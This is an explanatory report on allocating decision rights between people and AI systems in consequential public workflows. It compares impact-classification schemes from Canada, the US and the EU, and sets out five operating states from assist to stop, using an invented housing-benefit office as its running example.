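# Decision rights, escalation signals and operating states in AI-supported workflows with serious consequences

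## What a decision right is, and what makes a workflow consequential

Organisations that pay benefits, grant loans or treat patients make the same kinds of decision thousands of times, and many now use artificial intelligence for part of the work. The system may summarise a file, propose an answer, or put the answer into effect by changing a payment. Someone has to decide beforehand which of these it may do by itself and which need a person. Economists and management researchers discuss this as a question of "decision rights", a term they first used for companies no longer run by their owners.

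A workflow is the sequence of steps an organisation follows to handle a recurring piece of business. A step is one piece of work in that sequence, and a case is one item passing through it. An invented housing-benefit office, for example, pays part of the rent for low-income households and checks from time to time whether each payment is still right. The check is the workflow, and reading the payslips is a step. The review of one household, such as a couple whose grown-up daughter has just moved out, is a case.

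A decision is a choice among the possible outcomes of a case. In the invented office, the outcomes are to continue the benefit, change its amount or end it. A decision involves more than the final signature. *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (Sebastian, Weill and colleagues, 2026), a briefing that draws on thirty interviews with executives, divides a decision into framing the problem, acting on it and learning from the result. A system can do much of the framing without signing anything. If it has already sorted the couple's payslips into those that count as current income and those that do not, the officer who signs the new amount is choosing among the outcomes that the sorting left open.

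*Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (Jensen and Meckling, 1992) defines a decision right as "the right to decide on and to take an action". Jensen and Meckling use "right" without moral content, to mean that the decision will take effect, backed in the last resort by the force of the state. Inside an office, a decision takes effect because others recognise the authority to make it. The payments department acts on an officer's decision about the couple's rent because everyone there accepts that officers may settle that question. A decision right in a workflow is therefore the recognised authority to settle a given question, within limits. In Jensen and Meckling's example, a machine operator may run and maintain a machine but may not sell it and keep the money.

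People often confuse three other things with decision rights. One is a task, which is only a duty to do some work. The clerk who enters the couple's payslips has to enter them correctly but has no say in whether overtime counts as income.

Access is also easily confused with a decision right. An officer's login may let him end any benefit in the city, including his neighbour's, but it does not give him the right to do so. Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, make the same distinction for AI agents, which are systems that act through other software as well as producing text. Access controls determine whether an identity may reach a resource, but an agent that passes this check can still propose an amount or a recipient that nobody should allow. This is probably the easiest confusion to make with AI, because a system gets its powers when a technician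 issues its credentials, and the technician does not think of himself as appointing a decision-maker.

Permissions can also differ from custom. For example, every officer's login might allow them to end a benefit, but in practice they always ask a particular senior colleague first. New staff learn this within a week, but software configured from the table of permissions cannot. In *The Authority Resolution Framework*, Shariff (2026) argues that AI agents remove the human judgement that used to make up for such gaps, rather than creating the gaps themselves. He has not yet tested his proposed framework in any organisation, but the mechanism he describes is plausible.

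The third is accountability after the event. The head of the invented office must answer to the city council for a family wrongly cut off, though she never saw the file. At One New Zealand, the telecommunications company that Sebastian and colleagues use as their main example, every AI agent must have a named business owner who is accountable for its results before it goes into service. For an agent that reconciles financial records, the owner was the chief financial officer, and another finance manager looked after it day to day. Naming owners is good practice, but a company can have an owner for every agent and still have no rule about who may approve which entry.

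A workflow is consequential when its outcome can seriously affect someone's rights, health, safety, money or access to a service. The test applies to the outcome of the whole sequence, so a modest step can belong to a consequential workflow. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* takes a similar but wider approach, covering any decision that could affect legal rights, privileges or interests, even if the effect would not be serious. It counts a system as part of the decision even if the system only summarises a client's information for the officer who determines eligibility, but it excludes software that checks whether an applicant has filled in every mandatory field. Sebastian and colleagues use "consequential" more narrowly, for decisions that are well defined but costly to get wrong, and call ambiguous and risky decisions "strategic".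 Housing benefit involves both kinds. It is usually clear whether a household's income exceeds a limit, but often unclear whether two people at one address live as a couple.

### Four steps in a decision

If a decision is more than a signature, its parts can go to different people. The standard account of how to divide them comes from Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, who distinguish four steps. With the invented couple's case beside each, they are:

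- Initiation, the generation of proposals. Someone proposes to lower the couple's benefit because the household is smaller.
- Ratification, the choice of which proposals to carry out. Someone with the authority agrees to the lower amount, or refuses it.
- Implementation, the execution of what has been ratified. The payments department changes next month's transfer.
- Monitoring, the measurement of how well the people deciding have performed, and the rewards that follow. A supervisor later draws a sample of changed benefits and checks them.

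The same people usually initiate and implement a decision, and Fama and Jensen call these two steps "decision management". They call ratification and monitoring "decision control". Their rule is that no individual should have exclusive rights of management and control over the same decision. An officer may propose in one case and ratify in another, but she may not do both alone in the same case.

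Fama and Jensen wanted to explain how large corporations survive when the managers who run them do not own them. Managers who start and carry out a decision without bearing much of its financial effect are more likely to act against the interests of those who do bear it. One remedy is to make the people who decide bear the effect, as in a small firm whose owner makes every decision and loses her own money when she is wrong. Where that is impossible, the remedy is to give the steps of a decision to different people. Fama and Jensen cite a long-standing version of this rule from auditing, that whoever bills the customers should have no part in receiving or recording their payments.

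Separating the management of decisions from their control takes time and adds salaries, and Fama and Jensen do not recommend it everywhere. When one or two people hold all the knowledge a decision needs, letting them do both is efficient, provided that they also bear the risk. This exception would not apply to a housing-benefit office, however small, because an officer who wrongly ends someone's benefit does not risk losing her own home. Fama and Jensen expect even small and simple nonprofit organisations to separate management from control for the same reason.

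Fama and Jensen's argument about shareholders partly carries over to a public office that uses AI. They analyse only private organisations that depend on voluntary exchange, and they explain the separation of steps by competition, in which badly arranged firms fail. That explanation does not apply to a housing office, because a household cannot take its claim to a rival office and a badly arranged office does not go out of business. Their point about incentives still applies, and with more force, because the people who bear the loss cannot leave.

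The other difficulty is that, as *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) notes, the classic theories of delegation largely predate modern AI and do not consider organisations in which one of the deciders is an adaptive statistical model. In 1983, Fama and Jensen argued for separating the steps of a decision because people who decide with other people's money may serve themselves. A system that reads rent files has no financial interest of its own, so the case for separating the steps still holds but has to rest partly on the risk of error. If the system misreads a payslip when it prepares a proposal, it will probably misread the same payslip when it checks the proposal, and ratification will not catch the mistake. Motive still matters too, because the people who buy and configure the system may have a savings target to meet.

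### How the steps merge

In a paper office, the four steps were separate partly by design and partly by accident. One officer wrote the proposal on Monday, a senior colleague signed it on Wednesday, and a clerk in another room changed the payment on Friday. Anyone who noticed something odd had four days to say so. No rule had to require this delay, because paperwork was slow.

AI systems remove the delay, and they increasingly carry out more than one step. Gong and colleagues describe finance as moving from systems that analyse and recommend to systems that prepare orders, initiate payments and update records. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) reports the same shift in supply chains, where older tools mainly recommended and newer ones start and execute operational tasks. If the invented office gave its system access to both the files and the payment software, initiation and implementation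 would be seconds apart, and ratification would happen only if someone had built in a step for it. Gong and colleagues argue that an instruction to wait for approval cannot be binding while the same model, or the software that directs it, controls the path to execution. The approval requirement therefore has to be enforced at a point the system cannot bypass.

An Australian benefits case shows how quietly a step can go missing from a workflow. It involved ordinary automation that nobody describes as AI. Australia requires many unemployed people to attend appointments and search for jobs in return for income support, and it penalises repeated failures. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes what happened after parliament amended the rules in April 2022. Until then, if an official found that a person had persistently failed to meet the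 requirements and had no reasonable excuse, under the law the payment "must" be reduced or cancelled. The amendment changed "must" to "may", so officials also had to decide whether cancellation was right in the person's circumstances.

The software stayed the same. An official considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official found none, they recorded the failure, and the system immediately cancelled the payment. This continued until July 2024 and affected 964 people. The Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful.

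In every one of these cases a person decided whether there was an excuse, but nobody decided whether to cancel. In Fama and Jensen's terms, the officials supplied a finding and the software implemented a penalty, but nobody carried out the ratification that the new law called for. Monitoring also failed, because the quality checks at both agencies missed the error. When investigators asked what had changed in response to the amendment, the responsible department replied that the amendment was meant to reflect existing practice, so no change of process was needed. In December 2025 the department announced in *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (DEWR, 2025) that it would bring human decision-makers into the process. Reductions and cancellations were still on hold at that date.

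Under the old wording, the law offered no choice about the penalty, so automatic cancellation skipped no decision. The problem arose when the law created a new decision and nobody added it to the workflow. The automation was therefore not the only cause. A review triggered by software changes might well have missed this, because the software in Australia had not changed. The Government of Canada, for example, asks departments to reassess a system after significant modifications. It lists upgraded analysis, a different group of clients and use for another service, but not a change in the law.

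Steps can also merge in practice while the workflow chart still shows them as separate. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over what gets decided. An officer who receives a finished proposal with the supporting evidence already chosen has formal authority but may have little real authority. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) defines a "formation–authorisation gap" as the difference between the grounds and uncertainties that matter to a decision and those that the person authorised to make it can see, understand and challenge. The paper adds that the underlying asymmetry is not peculiar to AI. It can also arise when a minister signs what the department has drafted. One question in *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) is whether the worker who does the task may act on the AI's output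 or whether the output goes to a supervisor instead. Redirecting it from one to the other moves a decision right, even if the written rules don't change.

### The housing-benefit office

The figures for the invented office are also invented. It handles 1,000 reviews a week. The AI system reads each file and proposes to continue the benefit, change its amount or end it. The workflow suspends some cases and escalates them to a person with the authority to settle them. Three reviewers each have 30 hours a week for these escalated cases. A human review takes 30 minutes and costs €25. The reviewers decide 4% of their cases wrongly. Wrongly changing a benefit's amount costs €500.

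Three reviewers with 30 hours each have 90 hours a week, enough for 180 cases, or 18% of the week's work. Reviewing every case by hand would take 500 hours and cost €25,000 a week. The office therefore cannot send every case to a person, and each case it does send takes a place that another might have needed more. Reviewers also make mistakes, and in a full week of 180 cases they would get about seven wrong. The example does not put a price on wrongly ending a benefit, and €500 does not reflect the harm to a household that loses its home as a result.

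The figures don't determine what the system may do. Before it goes live, the head of the office has to answer these questions in writing. How serious is each of the three outcomes for a household, and what impact level does the workflow therefore get? Which of the five operating states, from assistance to a complete stop, applies at each step? Which signals in a file should send it to one of the three reviewers, and how strong must they be? Whose authority does the reviewer use when she overrules the proposal, and who holds it while that person is on leave? Who can halt the system if Monday's payments look wrong at 4 p.m. on Friday?

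## How to classify the impact of an AI-supported process

The head of the invented housing-benefit office has to start with how serious a wrong decision would be, because that affects how much she may leave to the system. An impact class is the level an organisation assigns to a process according to how much harm its decisions can do and how hard that harm is to undo. The class depends on how the decisions affect people, and the model matters only through those effects. The same language model can summarise restaurant reviews and benefit files, but only a mistake about the files can lead to someone losing their home. Very simple software can also do serious harm, as the unlawful cancellations in Australia showed. The Government of Canada's directive on automated decisions therefore covers rule-based programs and regression formulas as well as machine learning.

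### Five dimensions of harm

Severity is the size of the harm to one person when the decision is wrong. In the invented office, wrongly ending a benefit can lead to eviction, and wrongly lowering it can lead to rent arrears. The harm from wrongly continuing it is less obvious, but the household may receive a demand for repayment a year later, when the money is gone.

Reversibility means whether the harm can be undone, which people easily confuse with whether the transaction can be. An office can restore a payment in a minute, but it cannot give back a flat that the landlord has let to someone else. Public Services and Procurement Canada, which handles pay for Canada's public servants, seems to have confused the two when it assessed an AI assistant for its backlog of pay cases. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* rated the effects of a decision as likely reversible because staff can amend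 an incorrect transaction. An amendment corrects the pay record, but it does not undo a mortgage payment that the employee missed in the meantime.

Duration is how long the harm lasts. Longer-lasting harm is often harder to reverse, but even a two-day interruption in medical treatment can do permanent damage.

The number of people affected matters because an automated system tends to make the same mistake in every similar case. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2024) treats this dimension weakly. Its draft questions include one on the proportion of clients who will be subject to the tool, with bands from "0 to 25%" up to "100%", but none on their number. If the tool applied to the same proportion of clients, the answer would be the same for a programme with 300 clients and one with three million.

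The last dimension is whether the affected person can contest the decision. She can do so only if she learns of it, receives reasons she can answer, and gets a hearing before the harm is done. An appeal that takes eight months doesn't help a tenant whose landlord can evict her after two. Canada's assessment covers recourse, but as a measure that mitigates risk rather than a factor that makes a decision dangerous.

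### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian federal departments that fully or partly automate administrative decisions must score these dimensions using the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire. The October 2025 version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, of which 55 are for data, 52 for impact, 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and 8 for the type of decision. Another 41 questions, worth up to 75 points, cover mitigation, meaning whom the department consulted and what it has done about data quality, procedural fairness and privacy.

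The risk points add up to the raw impact score. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (60 out of 75), it deducts 15% from the raw score. It then divides the resulting score by 169 and finds the impact level in the table below. The table also gives the typical effects and the rule on final decisions from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

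| Level | Share of 169 points | Typical effects of a decision | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; reversible and brief | The system, without direct human involvement |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | The system, without direct human involvement |
| III | 51–75% | High; difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | A person |

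Suppose the invented office filled in the Canadian form and its system scored 95 of 169 points. That is 56.2%, or Level III, so a person would have to make the final decision in every case. If the office also earned 60 mitigation points, the minimum for the deduction, its score would fall to 80.75 points, or 47.8%. That is Level II, where the system may end a family's benefit by itself. The deduction moves a system from Level III to Level II for raw scores from about 86 to 99 points. It can also move a system from Level IV to Level III, where a person must still decide.

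The 2023 directive is no longer in force, so this result depends on whether its rule on final decisions survived. The draft in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) kept the dividing line between Levels II and III. It added that people take part in quality assurance and can override the system at the two lower levels, and review its output for accuracy and appropriateness at the two higher levels. The government adopted its amendments on 24 June 2025. Its summary in *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger transparency, senior accountability, testing and monitoring, but mentions no change in who decides. The October 2025 guidance to the questionnaire still states that human involvement increases with the level. The line between Levels II and III has therefore probably survived, but an office that relied on it would need to check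 the wording of the current directive.

The deduction is hard to defend at this line. Many of the draft mitigation questions concern documents: whether the department has a written process for testing its data for bias, whether it will publish that process, and whether an audit trail captures every recommendation. These measures can make errors rarer and easier to find, but a complete audit trail does not reduce the harm to a wrongly evicted family. It is also odd for good documentation to remove the requirement for a person to decide. The deduction does give departments a reason to do the work early, and Level II permits automatic decisions but does not require them, so a careful department can still keep a person in place. However, a reward that left the level unchanged, such as a longer interval between reviews, would give departments a similar incentive without removing the requirement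 for a person to decide.

PSPC's AI assistant qualified for the deduction by only 0.2 points. The department used an earlier form of the questionnaire, with 126 risk points and 46 mitigation points available. The assistant scored 54 risk points and 37 mitigation points, and the threshold for the deduction was 36.8 mitigation points. The deduction lowered the score to 46 but didn't change the impact level, because both 54 and 46 fall within Level II on that form.

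Another problem is that the form gives more weight to data than to impact, although it is meant to measure the impact of decisions. Even a system with the maximum score for the project, the type of decision and the impact has only 82 points, or 48.5%, and stays in Level II. It can reach Level III only with points for its data, its algorithm or its technical set-up. In practice, nearly every benefits system would get some of these points because it uses personal information. In PSPC's case, the questions on data contributed at least 25 of the 54 points and the questions on impact contributed 15.

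According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the Treasury Board set the points for each question by judging its significance relative to the other questions. This is a reasonable way to begin, but the weights do not come from records of harm, so 56.2% is neither a probability of harm nor a measurement of it. A difference of one or two points near a boundary should not matter much, although under the rules it can determine whether a person looks at the case.

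### Answers nobody knows

The Secretariat instructs departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, because a department that does not know whether it has an audit trail gets no credit for one. But for the risk questions, not knowing an answer can lower the impact level. If the invented office could not answer risk questions worth 11 of its 95 points, its score would fall to 84, or 49.7%, which would put it in Level II even though it had mitigated nothing.

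Departments first complete the form at the beginning of the design phase, when they know least. They have to complete it again before the system goes into service and then review it on a schedule, so a wrong early answer can be corrected. The instruction also keeps people from inflating a score with guesses. However, the second assessment replaces an unknown answer only if somebody has found the answer by then, and a department that has already reached Level II has little reason to look for it. Some questions, such as how long a wrongly cancelled benefit affects a household, will still be open at launch.

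A safer method is to calculate the score twice, once with the lowest option for each unknown answer and once with the highest. If both scores give the same level, the unknown answers do not matter yet. If the levels differ, the office should use the higher one until it has the answers. This takes almost no extra work and shows the head of the office which unknown answers are worth investigating.

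An assessor should name the person who would suffer from a wrong decision before scoring anything, because the scores may otherwise rest on the wrong considerations. PSPC rated the effect on people's economic interests as little or none, partly on the grounds that its prototype used synthetic data. It rated the effect on health and well-being as moderate, but its reasons were about the job satisfaction of the staff using the tool. The people whose pay was wrong hardly appear in either explanation, though the department described its clients as particularly vulnerable elsewhere on the form. These answers were provisional, since the project was still in its design phase.

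### Three other tests

The US Office of Management and Budget uses a single category instead of four levels. Its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 classes AI as high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This includes effects on access to housing, credit, employment and government services. An AI use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. Federal agencies must take minimum precautions for high-impact uses, including testing before launch, an impact assessment and a way for people to appeal.

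The phrase "principal basis" makes this test depend on how people work. The system's proposal may be one basis among several if an officer reads it together with the file and forms her own view, but it is the principal basis if she reads nothing else because forty more proposals are waiting. The same software could therefore be high-impact only when the workload is heavy, so an agency can apply the test sensibly only by classifying the software according to how it is used on busy days.

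The European Union's AI Act starts from a list of uses. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or is itself such a product, and must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. It is also high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III. That annex includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The invented office's system clearly belongs there. The list settles most cases quickly, and a supplier cannot avoid it by giving its system a low risk score.

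Article 6(3) exempts a listed system from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. This can apply when the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions but does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review, or only prepares for an assessment. The exemptions never apply to a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as their economic situation or behaviour. A supplier that relies on an exemption must document its reasons.

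The high-risk duties do not yet apply. For the uses in Annex III, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. Suppliers and users have more time to comply, but the decisions are as dangerous as before, so an office has no reason to delay classifying its process.

The matrix from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research, in the briefing by Sebastian and colleagues, is meant for companies and has no legal force. It classifies decisions by ambiguity and risk. The other three tests don't treat ambiguity as a separate dimension, but it is useful because clear and unclear rules call for different kinds of help from a machine, even when the stakes are equal. For example, One New Zealand's agent for reconciling financial records has a well-defined job, and its mistakes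 first affect the company, which can correct its own books. Deciding whether a couple's daughter has "really" moved out is more ambiguous, and a mistake affects the couple.

The matrix is weakest on its other axis, "risk", because that single term has to cover severity, reversibility, duration, the number of people affected and the ability to contest a decision. A company may also naturally think first of the risk to itself. The evidence behind the matrix is thin for this purpose too. Thirty interviews with executives can show how managers think about dividing decisions between people and machines, but not that companies using the matrix harm fewer customers.

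### A summary that omits one fact

Suppose the invented system only summarises files. The couple's file contains a letter explaining that their daughter is in hospital and will be back in three months. The summary leaves out the letter, and the officer lowers the benefit.

Canada's directive covers such summaries, but their impact level would probably be modest, since PSPC's assistant, which also writes case summaries, was rated Level II. The draft form has no question about what happens if the system leaves something out and the reader cannot tell. The closest question is about people the system wrongly includes or overlooks, so it covers whole clients rather than facts in their files.

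The American test gives the right answer if the agency is honest about whether its officers still open the file, because once they stop, the summary becomes the principal basis of the decision. The European test is less certain. The summary in this example changed the outcome, so it is difficult to say that it had no material influence, but a supplier could still argue that summarising is a preparatory task. That argument would be convincing for a tool that only indexed the documents. If the office bought a general-purpose summariser that was not intended for benefits and put it to a high-risk use, the office itself could take on the duties of a supplier under the AI Act.

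The matrix's result depends on what the user enters. Summarising a file looks clear and harmless, but using that summary to set a household's benefit does not. The office should therefore classify the decision that the summary feeds, and give the same class to every step that can change the outcome.

### A score that only sets the order of the queue

In another version of the example, the system scores each escalated case and the reviewers start with the highest score. The supplier might say that the score doesn't determine any decision, since every case eventually gets the same human review.

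That is true only while the reviewers keep up. They can handle 180 cases a week, so if the workflow escalates 200, the backlog grows by 20 a week and reaches 200 households after ten weeks. Reviewers take new cases with higher scores first, so a household with a low score may wait indefinitely. If the office suspends payment during the wait, the low score has in effect ended that household's benefit.

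Canada's directive sensibly covers systems that sort applications by machine-defined criteria and excludes sorting by legislated rules that require no judgement, such as age or province. A covered system can still receive a low impact level. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that prioritises active claims record 30 points and Level I, with no requirement for direct human involvement. This may be right for that system, particularly if the queue is short, but the same score would be wrong for a queue in which the households at the end lose their homes.

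M-25-21 can cover the queue because it applies to actions as well as decisions, and the score is plainly the principal basis for when a household gets an answer. An agency would then have to decide whether the delay has a significant effect. The AI Act explicitly lists some kinds of triage, including the ranking of emergency calls and of patients in emergency care, because a delay there can kill, but it does not list queues for benefit reviews. The supplier might claim the exemption for preparatory tasks, but would probably lose it if the score evaluated each household's finances or behaviour, since that is profiling. The result from the matrix again depends on whether its user thinks of delay as a risk. In practice, applying any of the four tests means working out what happens to the case at the bottom of the list.

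### A small error in thousands of cases

Suppose the invented system misreads one line of a standard rent form and sets every benefit €4 a month too low. Each household loses at most €48 a year, far less than the €500 that the example otherwise assumes for a wrong change. But the office reviews 1,000 households a week, so after ten weeks 10,000 households on low incomes are losing a total of €40,000 a month. None of the files looks wrong, so a reviewer who checks 180 of them will find the error only if she recalculates the rent, and few households will appeal over €4.

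This case is the hardest for Canada's assessment. The directive excludes systems that merely automate calculations, so an arithmetic error could fall outside it. Here the system also reads documents and proposes outcomes, which brings it into scope. But the form rates the effect on each person as small, and its question on the proportion of clients does not measure how many there are. The matrix is likely to fail in the same way. Each decision is clear and a mistake in it has minor consequences, so it looks like a good candidate for automation.

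The two legal tests do better, for reasons that have little to do with numbers. M-25-21 covers binding effects as well as significant ones, and a decision on the amount of a benefit binds the household even when the mistake is €4. The AI Act covers systems that reduce public benefits, whatever the amount. When the European Commission adds uses to Annex III, it must also consider whether a harm can affect many people, but individual offices do not repeat that assessment.

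An office can close the gap by classifying the rule as well as the case. For each rule the system applies, the office can estimate how many households a mistake would affect before someone noticed it. A four-euro error across 10,000 households adds up to 40,000 euros, which is serious. A weekly check that caught the error after 1,000 households would limit the total to 4,000 euros.

### Does a person at the end lower the class?

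Suppliers and managers often argue that a process belongs in a lower impact class if a person makes the final decision. They reason that the class measures how much harm a process can do, and that the person reduces this harm by catching wrong outputs before they take effect.

In the first premise, "how much harm" can mean two things. It can mean the harm a wrong decision does when it happens. A reviewer does not change that, because a wrongly evicted family loses its home whether or not a person reviewed the decision. It can also mean the harm expected over a year, which a reviewer can lower by making wrong decisions rarer. Impact class, as used here, measures the harm of a wrong decision when it happens, because severity and reversibility stay fairly stable, while the frequency of errors changes with every new software version and every staff absence.

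The second premise is a factual claim about whether human review works, and that varies from office to office. In the invented office, it cannot be true of every case. If the three reviewers had to sign all 1,000 reviews in their 90 hours, they would have 5.4 minutes for each, but a review takes 30 minutes. Even a reviewer with enough time cannot catch what she never sees, such as a letter missing from a summary or a case at the bottom of the queue.

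EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, which gives organisations a motive to add a person for show. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) cites the European data protection authorities' guidelines, which state that an organisation cannot avoid these rules "by fabricating human involvement". But the ICO, the British data protection regulator, considers that the rules on automated decisions do not apply when a recruiter goes through all the scores and profiles from an AI tool, has the CVs as well, and then decides on each candidate.

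The British example is the best support for the argument, but it only shows whether a decision counts as automated. It doesn't show how much the decision matters to the applicant, since a rejected candidate loses the same job whether or not the rules on automation apply.

Even if we accept both premises, the conclusion causes a problem, because organisations use the class to decide how much oversight a process needs. The EDPS (2026), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, advises that oversight should be proportionate to risk, with more formal and robust arrangements where the risk is high. If oversight also lowers the class, the reasoning is circular. The invented office is in Level III, so it adds a person. This lowers it to Level II, where no person is necessary, so the office removes her and returns to Level III.

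Canada's form is slightly circular in this way, since one of its questions is whether automation is full or partial. The effect is probably small, because PSPC's assistant received only two of a possible 126 points for partial automation. Departments also have to update the assessment when a system's functionality or scope changes, which should cover an office that classifies its system with a person involved and later removes that person.

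The argument is right that two processes with the same impact can carry different risks if one has a careful reviewer and the other has none. An organisation that ignored this would have no reason to pay for the reviewer. The office should give credit for good review when it decides what the system may do at each step, a decision it can revise whenever the evidence changes. Good review should not change the impact class, which depends on the possible harm.

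The invented office's workflow belongs at the equivalent of Level III, because wrongly ending a benefit can do high and lasting harm. The head should assign that level before she takes any reviewers or audit trails into account. The level applies to the whole workflow, but she may still give the system more freedom to continue a benefit than to end one, because the three outcomes are not equally dangerous.

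## The five operating states and the rules for moving between them

The impact level does not determine who does what when a file arrives, so the head of the invented housing-benefit office must choose an operating state for each step. An operating state is the rule for what the AI system may do and what a person must do at that step. The five states are assist, recommend, approve, escalate and stop. Different steps of one workflow can be in different states, and the head can change a step's state without changing the model.

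### Four questions that define a state

Suppliers can call almost anything a "recommendation", so it is safer to define the states by who produces the options, who selects one, who authorises it to take effect, and what happens if nobody responds. "Approve" has two rows in the table because people use the word for two different arrangements.

| State | Who produces the options | Who selects | Who authorises | If nobody responds |
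|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assist | A person | A person | A person | Nothing changes |
| Recommend | The system; a person may add others | A person | A person | The proposal remains a proposal |
| Approve: human approval | The system | The system | An authorised person, case by case | The action does not take effect |
| Approve: delegated approval | The system | The system | The system, within limits a person wrote beforehand | The action takes effect if it is within the limits |
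| Escalate | The message lists some; the recipient may add others | The recipient | The recipient | The case stays suspended and goes to a deputy |
| Stop | Nobody | Nobody | Only an authorised person can order a restart | The halt continues |

Under assist, the system might put the couple's payslips in date order and point out a missing month. Under recommend, it proposes a lower benefit, but the officer still has to decide what the outcome should be. Under human approval, the system has prepared the new amount, the start date and the letter to the couple, and the officer only has to say yes or no.

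Some experimental evidence supports treating generating options and selecting one as separate steps. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people worked on a dynamic control task with different parts automated. They performed significantly worse when they and the system generated options jointly than when either did so alone. Automating the selection lowered their workload and improved their awareness of the situation, but performance rose only slightly. Handling a rent file is very different from a control task, so these results may not carry over to benefit officers. But the results do show that "the human and the machine decide together" is too vague a description of a step.

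### Two meanings of "approve"

An officer who approves a change has agreed to it for that particular household. When the system approves a change, it applies a rule that a person agreed to earlier, and nobody has looked at the household. An annual report could truthfully state that the office approved every change without showing which of these had happened.

The person who wrote the rule remains responsible for it. Suppose the head allows the system to continue a benefit when nothing in the file has changed, and to alter the amount by up to €50 a month when nobody has joined or left the household. By setting these limits, she has made one decision that applies to hundreds of cases. If a limit is wrong, she cannot blame an officer for missing the error, because no officer reviewed those cases. The office's log should therefore record either an officer's name or the number of the written limit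 that the system applied, and never just "approved".

For the remaining steps, the head decides that the system will assist with reading the file and recommend an answer on whether two people live as a couple, but that a human must always approve ending a benefit. The reviewers' 90 hours a week are for escalated cases, so other officers have to find time for these approvals. A Canadian department at Level III could not have copied this arrangement under the 2023 directive, because the system continues some benefits by itself.

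### Escalate and stop interrupt the allocation

Assist, recommend and the two forms of approval allocate authority between the system and the staff. Escalate and stop interrupt that allocation. Once the workflow escalates the couple's case, the system loses its usual authority over that case until the recipient settles the question. A stop can also halt a function, such as all changes of amount, or the whole system. The five states therefore do not form a scale from less to more automation. For example, a step under delegated approval can escalate one case and continue with the next a second later.

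Escalation also differs from a routine check because it depends on the case. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) uses "checkpoint" for a pause that occurs at a fixed step in every case, however good the output. Human approval is a checkpoint in this sense. In one of the paper's examples, a public organisation's system sorts incoming documents and emails them to the responsible unit. The designers considered having an expert confirm every dispatch. As the classifier became more accurate, they left this checkpoint out of the live system and sent only the low-confidence items to an expert. In this report's terms, the step moved from human approval to delegated approval with escalation.

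Safin and Balta define escalation as a pause that the agent itself initiates. This definition is too narrow for a benefits office, because an agent that has confidently misread a letter will not pause. The workflow software and any officer must also be able to escalate a case.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) uses a finer vocabulary than the five states. It replaces the usual choice between allowing and denying an action with six interventions: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. Programmers need these distinctions because cutting an agent's permissions is a different operation from delaying its next step. Officers probably don't need them, because for officers pausing and deferring both suspend a case, and narrowing moves it to a lower state. Rolling back is a repair, since it happens after the action has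 taken effect.

### What earlier scales capture and miss

The best-known scale of automation comes from research on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) sets out ten levels. Sheridan simplified the wording in 1992, and *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) reproduces that version. The table paraphrases it and adds the operating state nearest to each level.

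| Level | What the computer does | Nearest operating state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | None; the person works alone |
| 2 | Offers all the alternatives | Assist |
| 3 | Narrows them down to a few | Recommend |
| 4 | Suggests one | Recommend |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Human approval |
| 6 | Gives the person limited time for a veto, then acts | Delegated approval |
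| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Delegated approval |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Delegated approval |
| 9 | Acts, and decides whether to inform the person | None of the five |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | None of the five |

The scale was a reply to the common view that a system is either automated or not. Critics later complained that it gave designers no guidance, but according to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, it was never meant to. Its most useful feature for an office is the border between levels 5 and 6. Inagaki argues that human final authority ends there, because from level 6 the computer can act without anyone's agreement. The scale does not cover written limits, so a system that may change a benefit by €5 and one that may end it can both be at level 7. It also does not cover cases that leave the normal procedure.

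A single level of automation for a whole job hides differences between its parts. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore assigns a separate level to each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. In the invented office, these would be collecting the payslips, calculating the income, choosing the new amount and changing the payment. Inagaki reports that a committee of the US National Research Council applied such distinctions to air traffic control. It concluded that acquisition and analysis should be highly automated but that human controllers should make the decisions, with a few decision aids as exceptions. Pilots and their autopilots would carry out those decisions.

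This profile suits a workflow much better than a single number does, but it omits authorisation. In Fama and Jensen's terms, the functions go from initiation to implementation without ratification, the step that also disappeared in Australia. The model also should not be used to predict how officers will behave. Human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree with one of their critics that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems.

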